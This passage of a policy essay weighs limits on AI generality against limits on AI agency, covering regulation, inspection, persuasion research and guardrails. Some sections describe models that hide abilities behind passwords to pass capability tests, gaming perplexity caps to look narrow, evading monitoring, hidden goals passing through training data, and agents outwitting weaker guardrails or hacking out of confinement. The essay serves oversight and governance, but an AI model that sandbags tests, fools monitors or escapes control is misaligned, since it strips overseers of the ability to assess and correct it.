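| Proteins that attach to a target | BindCraft: 10% to 100% | GPT-6.2: about 11%, with specialised help | Probably the specialist |

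None of these comparisons is clean. Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general model with extra training, and Gemini benefited from another year of progress. But they suggest the same pattern as the beam model, that specialists do best in fields with their own kind of data and worst in work that people do mainly in words.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a plan that combines both limits. He called its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that exceed people in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, and have limited autonomy. The plan's main medical evidence was an earlier Microsoft system, MAI-DxO. At its most accurate setting, it correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while experienced doctors working without colleagues or reference books averaged about 20%. MAI-DxO is a general language model playing the role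 of a panel of doctors, and it performed best with OpenAI's o3. Microsoft's best example of a superhuman specialist therefore applies general abilities to a narrow task, so it provides little evidence for the kind of narrowness that is hard to undo.

Cost also favors general models when there are many fields to serve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each field, while a specialist model costs $20 million. Specialists are cheaper in total for up to 52 fields, and the general model is cheaper beyond that. There are far more than 52 kinds of paid work. Small fields, such as repairing old church organs, would never get a $20 million model of their own, but a general model could be adapted to each for $1 million.

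### Would the world lose much?

In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He would rule out only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so people could still use all the others, alone or in combinations under human control. He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. He also thinks science doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist, because it has human ones who would benefit greatly from better tools.

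He admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, and calls this "a real cost", but argues that waiting is reversible. If general agents turn out to be worth having, people can build them once somebody knows how to make them safe, and almost everyone will still benefit.

People who die waiting for a delayed treatment won't benefit from it, so the delay is worth quantifying. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the limit postpones by five years treatments that would save a million lives a year. Five million people would die as a result. With a world population of about eight billion, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously will consider that a low threshold. But the calculation assumes that the limit works, and a limit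 that only moved the work to a less careful developer would cause the deaths without reducing the risk.

The "surprisingly little" claim therefore seems right about what people could eventually have but too optimistic about how soon. It is also more convincing for superhuman science tools than for ordinary office work, where much of an agent's value is that it can work unsupervised. Aguirre expects fewer jobs to disappear entirely if nobody builds AGI, which some people would consider a benefit and employers a cost.

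### One company's cost and everyone's cost

Aguirre's estimate also assumes the limit applies to everyone. The calculation is different for a company deciding alone whether to adopt it. Suppose two companies sell AI services and customers prefer systems without the limit. The figures are invented sales in billions of dollars.

| Who accepts the limit | First company's sales | Second company's sales | Total |
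|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the first | 10 | 85 | 95 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The first company loses 80% of its sales if it accepts the limit alone and 20% if both companies do. Most of the larger loss comes from customers switching to its rival, which a rule binding both would prevent. But each company could then raise its sales from 40 to 85 by cheating. Both also sell more with no limit at all, so neither has a financial reason to ask for the rule, and the case for it has to rest on safety.

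The two limits differ in how much they weaken a company against its competitors. A company that only wants to work in one field loses little or nothing by staying there, and driverless cars show that such a product can succeed. For a laboratory that sells one model to everybody, narrow competence would mean giving up most of its business, while narrow permission would mostly mean selling the same model as many separate products. Limiting agency hurts nearly every seller, because customers in almost any field would prefer to have the work done for them, and the approval example suggests that this preference will grow every year.

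When a limit on AI agency applies to everyone, how much is lost depends on the kind of work. In high-frequency trading, speed is valuable mainly because it beats the other traders. If every firm had to keep a person in the loop, they would all be slower and the public would hardly notice. In medical research, if a laboratory needs an extra year to find a drug, its patients wait an extra year, whether or not its competitors are just as slow. A universal limit on agency therefore sacrifices little where speed matters mainly for beating competitors, but it still sacrifices a lot in the work people most want AI to do.

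## What a regulator can define, measure and check

In the example of the two AI companies, each gains by cheating, so a limit that binds everyone depends on someone detecting violations. Detection requires an agreed measure of agency or generality, and access to wherever the measurement must be made.

### One model, scored twice

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales are a reasonable place to start, because each level has a description that an inspector could apply.

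- Autonomy depends on how much a person still has to do. At 2, the person must stay engaged and be ready to take over. At 3, the system does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. At 4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at 5 it needs no oversight at all.
- Efficacy is in effect a sum. The size of a system's effects counts from 1 (minor) to 3 (comprehensive). Simulated surroundings add nothing to that, acting through people adds 1, and acting on physical objects adds 2.
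- Goal complexity is 1 for a single goal that the system pursues directly, 3 for a goal that it splits into subgoals, and 4 if it has to balance and order many of them. At 5, the system also generates goals of its own.
- Generality is 1 for a single task, 2 for a closely related set such as board games, 3 for several unlike fields, 4 for most fields of human thought and 5 for all of them.

Suppose a company sells one leading model as two products. In one, customers type questions into a chat window. In the other, the model uses a browser and a payment account to buy what customers need, within a monthly limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not score this pair, so the scores below are rough estimates based on their levels.

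| Scale | Chat window | Browser and payment account |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Goal complexity | 3 | 4 |
| Generality | 4 | 4 |

Adding the browser doesn't change the model's generality, because the model is the same. Buying a train ticket is arguably a new task, but the upper levels of the scale are based on fields of thought, and the chat version could already compare the trains and explain how to book one. If a regulator counted individual tasks instead, every new tool would raise generality, and the two limits would become hard to tell apart.

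The agency scores depend on settings. If the company makes the model ask before each payment, its autonomy score drops from 4 to 3, but a customer may be able to turn that check off. Efficacy is hard to score because the scale has one category for systems that affect the world only through human intermediaries and another for systems that handle physical objects, and a bank transfer fits neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as a rough guide that needs refining, and a law based on it would need an extra category for the kind of agent that companies now sell to the public.

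An inspector can measure a model's breadth once, at the developer, and the result holds for every copy. Measuring agency mostly requires inspecting each deployment, and Meta's Muse alone has more than ten million accounts.

### Testing whether a model is narrow

Showing that a model is narrow means showing that it lacks abilities, which is harder than showing that it has them. Suppose a company claims that its model is competent only in contract law, and an inspector tests it in 60 other fields chosen at random. If the model is competent in 1 in 20 of the other fields, the chance that at least one test reveals this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it is competent in only 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 6%. Random tests are therefore likely to expose a general model labelled as narrow, but they can easily miss a single dangerous extra skill.

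A developer might also train a model to fail the tests on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. An inspector therefore needs permission to retrain a copy of the model, not just to prompt it. Retraining would also expose unlearning that wears off.

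These tests can check whether a model's competence is narrow, but not whether its permissions are, since an inspector who tested the model behind the airline's booking assistant would find a general model. They also cover one model at a time, so they would miss a network of specialist models that is general only as a whole.

### Whether an inspector can find goals at the developer

Regulators may not have to measure agency at each deployment. If training gives a model its goals, an inspector can look for the cause at the developers, of which there are few. The inspector could read the training code and reward rules and check for any signal that depends on the effects of the model's outputs. Aguirre describes hardware that could support this through "attested training", in which chips produce cryptographic proof that a training run used a particular program, dataset and amount of computing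 power. A developer of Scientist AI could use such a proof to show that its main training run did not reward the model for the consequences of its outputs.

This seems mostly right about goal-directedness. At present, an inspector would find reinforcement learning at every leading developer, so the rule would either ban the industry's standard method or require a judgement about which rewards are dangerous. The evidence for that judgement is weak, because the results from o3 and Olmo 3 conflict. Consequence-invariant training also restricts how people choose between finished versions, and chips don't record why they chose one over another.

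The objection is weaker for the rest of agency. A clean training record doesn't show what happens after release, when a user can put an honest Predictor in a loop or retrain a stolen copy. But OpenAI and Meta run their agents largely on servers they control, so an inspector at the company could in principle see which tools millions of agents can use. Regulators could then do much of the checking at a few sites. These inspections would not cover models with public weights, which anyone can run at home.

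### What the European Union measures

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, regulates breadth much more directly than agency. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer puts it on the market. The same model therefore meets the definition whether it is used in a chat window or in an agent that makes purchases.

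"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission added a numerical threshold in its guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines make an exception for models that exceed the threshold but perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather.

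The Act presumes that a general model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before the duties began.

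The Act has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but sets no maximum. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Agency can therefore bring a model under stricter supervision, but these rules do not cap it. A company that adds agency by retraining somebody else's model may also avoid the developer's duties, because under the guidelines these normally apply only if retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power, and reward training can take much less than that.

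Rules written specifically for agents are rare. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* found only one formal framework for agents, which Singapore released in January 2026, and none in the EU or the United States. Singapore's framework covers systems that "can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives", but states that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It is guidance and creates no licence that a regulator could withdraw. California's law on frontier models, which took effect the same month, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so large developers must explain how they manage that risk, but they may still build the agent.

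### Why computing power is a poor proxy

Regulators use computing power as a measure because they can count it. Aguirre wants hard caps on it for the same reason, though he calls it a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk". Computing power is an even worse proxy for agency, because the chat window and the purchasing agent contain the same model and so took the same amount of computing power to train.

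Computing power is only a rough guide to how general a model is. According to Aguirre, the protein model AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4, which is the pattern a regulator would hope for. But a large weather model can take more than a small chatbot, which is why the Commission needed its exception. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the computing power used to train a teacher model would also count towards any student distilled from it. This would stop developers from hiding a huge training run behind a small model, but a small, harmless specialist could then exceed the cap because its teacher was enormous.

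The capability that any compute threshold allows also changes over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for general models, 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve in five years roughly what 10²⁷ achieves now, since 2.5⁵ is about 98. He accepts that the caps would have to come down and might eventually become irrelevant.

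### Tiers, liability and a flat ban

Aguirre's scheme uses computing power and also sorts systems by how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have to a strong degree.

| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
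| RT-2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Any system above the computing caps | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second while the system runs. The ban would last until countries agreed to raise the caps. Aguirre adds that some systems belong in a higher tier than their properties suggest, such as a narrow, passive system with expert knowledge of virology.

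Liability law would apply sooner, since it needs no new agency. The developer of a system that is strong in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody proves a mistake. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from any company involved, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The ordinary rules would apply if a developer showed that its system is weak, narrow, passive, small or safe. Aguirre expects companies to avoid building full AGI once they bear the risk, but he doesn't think lawsuits can prevent a very large disaster, and no company could pay for one.

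A driverless car that matches expert drivers is strong in autonomy and intelligence. Scientist AI, if it worked, would be strong in generality and intelligence. Both fall in RT-2, so the scheme nominally treats the two limits as equally good, but its definitions separate them. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks, and as passive only if it can do little without a person "even under modest modification". Putting a loop around a model is a very modest modification, so if a Predictor turned out to make a good agent, it would move up to RT-3. Nobody can turn a car's software into a general assistant with a few hundred lines of code.

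That wording has the practical advantage of letting an inspector test agency at the developer, by spending a few weeks trying to turn the model into an agent and measuring the result. But the result depends on the inspector's skill. The gap of up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds on the same model suggests how misleading a mediocre attempt could be, and a better scaffold might appear the month after the model passes.

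*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single limit instead. It ranks systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches, chooses tools and their inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. An inspector could often determine the level directly from the scaffold, which makes this scale easier to apply than one based on how engaged the user has to be.

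They compare the levels on 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness. They conclude that risk grows as people hand over control, and they find no clear benefit in the top level. To show the value of human control, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The analysis is conceptual and does not measure how much risk each step adds.

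The line is also less sharp than it seems. Coding agents, which are among the most useful AI products on sale, routinely write and run code. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a sandbox may be acceptable. But that depends on the sandbox working, and the failures of 2026 began with sandboxes that people had set up wrongly. A driverless car can't reach the top level of the scale, however little help it needs, because it doesn't write code.

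### How to word an exemption for narrow AI

Any limit on generality needs an exemption for narrow systems, and small differences in its wording can change which systems qualify. Aguirre's version covers AI with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which the developer specifically designed and trained it. The design and training condition matters more than the limit on scope, because it excludes general models that are only permitted to do narrow tasks. The airline's assistant would not qualify, since nobody trained its underlying model only to book flights. However, a system that is expert only in building AI would seem to qualify.

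One draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would restrict the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while preserving "access to current, safe AI applications". That exemption isn't limited to narrow AI, since today's general chatbots are current and many people would call them safe. Training scale is easier to verify than narrowness, but limiting it protects narrow AI only when the training run is small. A new narrow system that needed a very large run would have to ask for special treatment.

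### The argument about perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, and use it to set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own results even though they help its competitors. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

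The beam model's perplexity of 1.08 is calculated from its loss. Loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power as a measure to regulate. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model under the same computing cap, but the improvement will show in the model's perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity for that reason.

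Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it makes a poor limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, the reasons are that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test, and that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

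| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either model, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before o3, even though it scores below o3.

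A perplexity limit could be quite easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is. Suppose that one token in 300 contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a million. They would add 13.8 ÷ 300, or about 0.05, to its loss. If OpenAI's figures use the same units, that is more than the whole gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do some good and is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but they prefer other ways to slow development.

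Much progress would continue even if developers complied honestly with a cap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with public weights and found that capability among models with equal perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of public-weight reasoning models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at best halve the speed of progress.

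The exchange matters for both limits, although neither side said so. Kaplan's third objection is the serious one for agency, because reward-seeking grew during o3's reinforcement learning. A cap on perplexity would restrict better prediction, which is all that Scientist AI offers, but not the rewards used in training. Perplexity might be more useful for measuring breadth. An inspector could calculate it separately on texts about medicine, law, software and other fields. A true specialist would do well on one and badly on the others, and the beam model would pass easily. But a developer could make a general model look narrow just by spoiling its predictions on the test texts, as in the trick with the letter Z.

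Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can currently compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their heights. A limit for all companies would require a shared test on text that no developer had seen. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and sharing the data. Evasion of monitoring is closer than loss to what people fear about agency, but it's harder to reduce to a number.

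### What a rival state's inspectors could see

Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, or American ones in a Chinese data centre, would have less access than any domestic regulator and more reason to suspect cheating. They could verify computing power more easily than anything else. Very few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them, so the two governments could keep a fairly complete count. Aguirre describes chips that would report their use, stop working without a renewed licence and connect only to approved chips. Inspectors could also check roughly where these chips are by timing their replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. None of this requires a government to show its rival any data or models.

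These records would show how much training took place but would reveal much less about what kind it was. In reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating answers, as it does in ordinary use, so training and use may look alike from outside. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see the attested program and data, which are the secrets a rival most wants to protect.

| Limit | What foreign inspectors could check | How the state could undo it afterwards |
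|---|---|---|
| Training without rewards for consequences | Attested records of declared training runs | Retrain a copy, with comparatively few chips |
| No tools or loop around a general model | The declared sites, while they are there | Write a scaffold |
| Narrow permission | The settings on the day of the visit | Change the settings |
| Narrow competence | Tests on a copy of the model, and the size of training runs | Train a general model, or use an existing one |

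Negotiators on nuclear weapons worry about breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a bomb after it stopped complying. Limits on AI have a breakout time too. For limits on tools and permissions, it is a few hours or days. For limits on breadth, it could be months, and chip records might reveal the attempt. Aguirre puts a cluster of about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Running at full speed, it would take 116 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and almost 32 years to reach 10²⁷. A state that wanted to go faster would need many more chips, which are hard to hide.

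That advantage applies only to models that do not exist yet. Both countries already have general models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so inspectors who watched a government delete its copy could not know whether others remained.

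## Dangers each limit leaves, and what combining them adds

Either limit would leave some dangers in place even if nobody broke it. A general system with no goals can still help a poisoner, and an agent confined to one field can still do terrible harm within it. Both limits mainly target loss of control, in which the harm comes from the system's own aims. They do less against misuse, in which a person supplies the harmful aim and the system needs only the ability to help.

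### What people can do with a system that has no goals

Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives or write propaganda for an election. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre explains why a capable system would make such projects easier. A rich criminal can already hire chemists, but has to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. Any of them might refuse or go to the police. A system without goals will do neither unless somebody adds a check. It doesn't resist shutdown because it has no preferences, and for the same reason it doesn't object to helping with a weapon. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come from the guardrail and whoever controls access.

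Researchers have measured persuasion more directly than any other kind of misuse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

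| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. Most returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by about four points afterwards.

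The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

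The models in these experiments had a goal, since they were instructed to persuade. But they could do almost nothing except send text, so taking away a model's tools does little against this danger. The Predictor would not write the messages itself, but a campaign could have an ordinary model draft 100 of them and use the Predictor to estimate which one would sway a particular voter. Honest estimates would make the campaign more effective. One limit on affordances, the speed cap, did remove the AI's lead, but few people would want an assistant that takes a minute and a half to write 50 words.

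The effect also extended to donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

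### Why persuasion looks weaker outside the laboratory

Most of the change in opinion had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect in the first three experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Hidden persuasion changed opinions much less than open persuasion in an eight-week trial with 3,160 people by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21. One likely reason is that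 few people often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Even a 1-point shift, though, would amount to a million people among 100 million users.

Campaigns have trouble getting voters to listen. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people out of every 100,000 texted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans, who paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect election results and advertisements don't converse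 with voters as chatbots do.

All this concerns political messages, but Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts much more as persuasion, including building relationships and capturing attention. Linch considers AI's persuasive abilities much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. The reassuring results depend on people ignoring messages they did not ask for, so they may not apply to someone who asks an assistant which mortgage to take.

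### Users who stop checking, and owners who gain power

An honest system can do harm if its users trust it too much. Consider a doctor who asks the Predictor 20 questions a day and checks every answer. If one answer in 50 is wrong, the doctor finds a mistake every two or three days and has good reason to keep checking. If one in 5,000 is wrong, the doctor finds about one a year and will probably stop checking. A better system makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them reach patients unnoticed. This is neither misuse nor loss of control in the usual sense, because nobody has a harmful aim.

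A manager who defers completely to the Predictor can also undo the limit on agency, without any extra software. Always carrying out the plan with the highest estimate does the same job as the code in the shop example. The Predictor still has no goals, but the business runs much as it would under an agent.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* cites the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have played a part in several suicides. A model can learn to flatter when its training rewards answers that users like. Consequence-invariant training gives no such reward, so the Predictor should be less prone to flattery.

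The owners of a system without goals may gain the most from it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways that persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and governments might get the best systems, or everyone might get them but the companies that build them would decide which causes the systems argue for. Prediction could also concentrate power. A government could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each citizen is to join a protest, then arrest those with the highest scores, and the guardrail would not prevent this if the government runs it. Earlier rulers needed large numbers of informers and police, some of whom might refuse.

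Aguirre's remedies in Keep the Future Human are mostly institutional: publicly owned or non-profit developers, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. He is wary of publishing model weights because, although it would spread power more widely, it would also let anyone remove the safeguards.

### What a narrow agent can do in its own field

An article in Transformer predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else, because AI's abilities have developed unevenly. A malicious biologist needs a model that is good at biology, whether or not it can also translate a poem. The article gives no data, but its argument is hard to dispute for misuse.

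*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes a narrow model that their company used to propose new medicines. The model normally avoided toxic molecules. As an exercise, the researchers changed its scoring to favour toxicity, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. They made none of them. The model had almost no agency and knew nothing outside chemistry, so neither limit would have stopped the exercise. The performance of the narrow tool that did best at recognising immune escape suggests that biological design models pose a similar problem. For now, causing harm with such models still takes a person with a laboratory, so the danger is misuse.

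Hacking is harder to classify. Transformer counts loss of control among the risks that do depend on general intelligence, but malicious software has been escaping its makers' control for decades. In 2017, a program called NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by an American estimate. NotPetya copied itself by fixed methods, but an agent expert only in hacking could find new methods as defenders blocked the old ones. It might also keep going after its owner wanted it to stop.

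An autonomous agent that can only hack would be narrow by any test of breadth, but hacking is the skill a system needs to escape confinement. A rule that permits autonomy in a single field must therefore exclude hacking as well as AI research.

A narrow system can also be dangerous when it works as its owner intends. Countries with nuclear weapons rely on hidden submarines to deter a first strike, because an enemy can't destroy submarines it can't find. A model that only located submarines from sensor data would weaken that deterrent. In a crisis, the side that feared losing its submarines would have more reason to fire first, even though nobody had lost control of the model or, in many people's view, misused it.

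| Danger, if the limit itself holds | Kind | General system without agency | Agent confined to one field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown or seeking power | Loss of control | Much smaller | Much smaller, except in hacking and AI research |
| Help with weapons | Misuse | Remains, unless a guardrail refuses | Remains only if the field is dangerous |
| Mass persuasion | Misuse | Remains | Remains only in systems built to write or talk |
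| Users who stop checking | Neither | Remains in every field | Remains in one field |
| Owners who gain power | Often misuse | Remains | Smaller for each system, but one company can own many |

The last column assumes that the system is competent only in a narrow area, because a general model that is only permitted to do narrow tasks still has its knowledge of weapons and its skill at persuasion. When a system lacks that knowledge, limiting generality prevents more misuse than limiting agency does.

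### Using a general predictor to guard and train narrow agents

The two limits can be combined. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding Scientist AI as a guardrail for narrow agents, such as driverless cars and medical systems, to catch actions that would cause harm outside the agent's field or far in the future.

The 2025 version generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the risk that a proposed action would break the rule under those interpretations, and rejects the action if the risk is too high. Suppose an agent that designs pesticides has to avoid "anything toxic". The system might give a 70% probability that the rule means toxic only to people and 30% that it also covers bees. If a new compound has a 1% chance of harming people and an 80% chance of harming bees or people, the overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 25%. A guardrail that used only the more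 likely interpretation would have estimated the risk at 1% and allowed the compound.

The general system could also train the specialist. Bengio and colleagues propose using distillation and synthetic data to make narrow systems that inherit some of a Scientist AI's ability to generalise but whose knowledge is limited to the relevant science. Synthetic data is useful because describing how something works often takes far less information than answering questions about it. In their example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. A program that has the rules can generate any number of practice games. In the same way, a Scientist AI with good theories of how molecules bind could generate practice problems for a model that designs drugs. That model would not need to be trained on novels or hacking manuals, so it should have little skill at deceiving people or breaking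 into computers.

When one model learns from another's output, whether the teacher has goals may matter as much as the subject it teaches. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists, which never mentioned owls, came to prefer them too. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. If preferences can pass through data that looks unrelated, nobody can be sure of filtering out a teacher's hidden goals by inspecting what it writes. A Scientist AI that worked as intended would have no goals to pass on.

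In a laboratory, the two kinds of system could divide the work. Bengio and colleagues would have Scientist AI propose experiments according to how much each one should reduce uncertainty about competing theories. If two theories are equally likely and both predict that an experiment will succeed, running it won't help distinguish them. If one theory gives it a 90% chance of success and the other 10%, the result provides about 0.53 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle which theory is right. People could then run the best experiment themselves or have a narrow robot do it. This partly answers the objection that a system that never acts would be a poor scientist.

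### A guardrail as capable as the agent

A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Otherwise, the agent could find an action whose harm the guardrail fails to predict, much as a strong chess player sets traps that a weaker one can't see.

This condition is hard to meet for a general agent at the frontier. Somebody has to build a second system to the same standard, using a training method that nobody has tried at that scale, and finish it before the agent goes into use. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, an agent whose guardrail ran six months behind could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the guardrail could follow, and after a year's delay, nearly six times as long. A developer could hold the agent back until the guardrail caught up, but a rival might release its own agent without waiting.

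The requirement also brings back the danger that someone steals the Predictor and turns it into an agent. A Predictor good enough to guard the best agent contains most of what is needed to build a comparable one, so a thief would need only its weights and code to run it in a loop. Anyone who uses a Predictor to guard a general agent therefore has to secure both, because both are dangerous.

Narrow agents are easier to guard, and this may be the best reason for combining the limits. A driving system can't plan a deception, so a guardrail doesn't need exceptional intelligence to check it. Speed is the harder problem, because a car at 45 miles per hour covers 20 metres in a second, and a large model has no time to examine each turn of the wheel. The model could check a new route or a software update instead. An AI system that designs proteins at a superhuman level is more difficult to guard,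 because its guardrail has to predict a new protein's effects about as well as the system can.

False alarms add to the burden. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. It will stop almost all of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless actions. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, the company needs 21 full-time reviewers, who will see roughly 1,000 false alarms for every real one and may well start approving everything. Cutting the false alarms to one harmless action in 10,000 would leave about 100 a day, which one person could review in under two hours.

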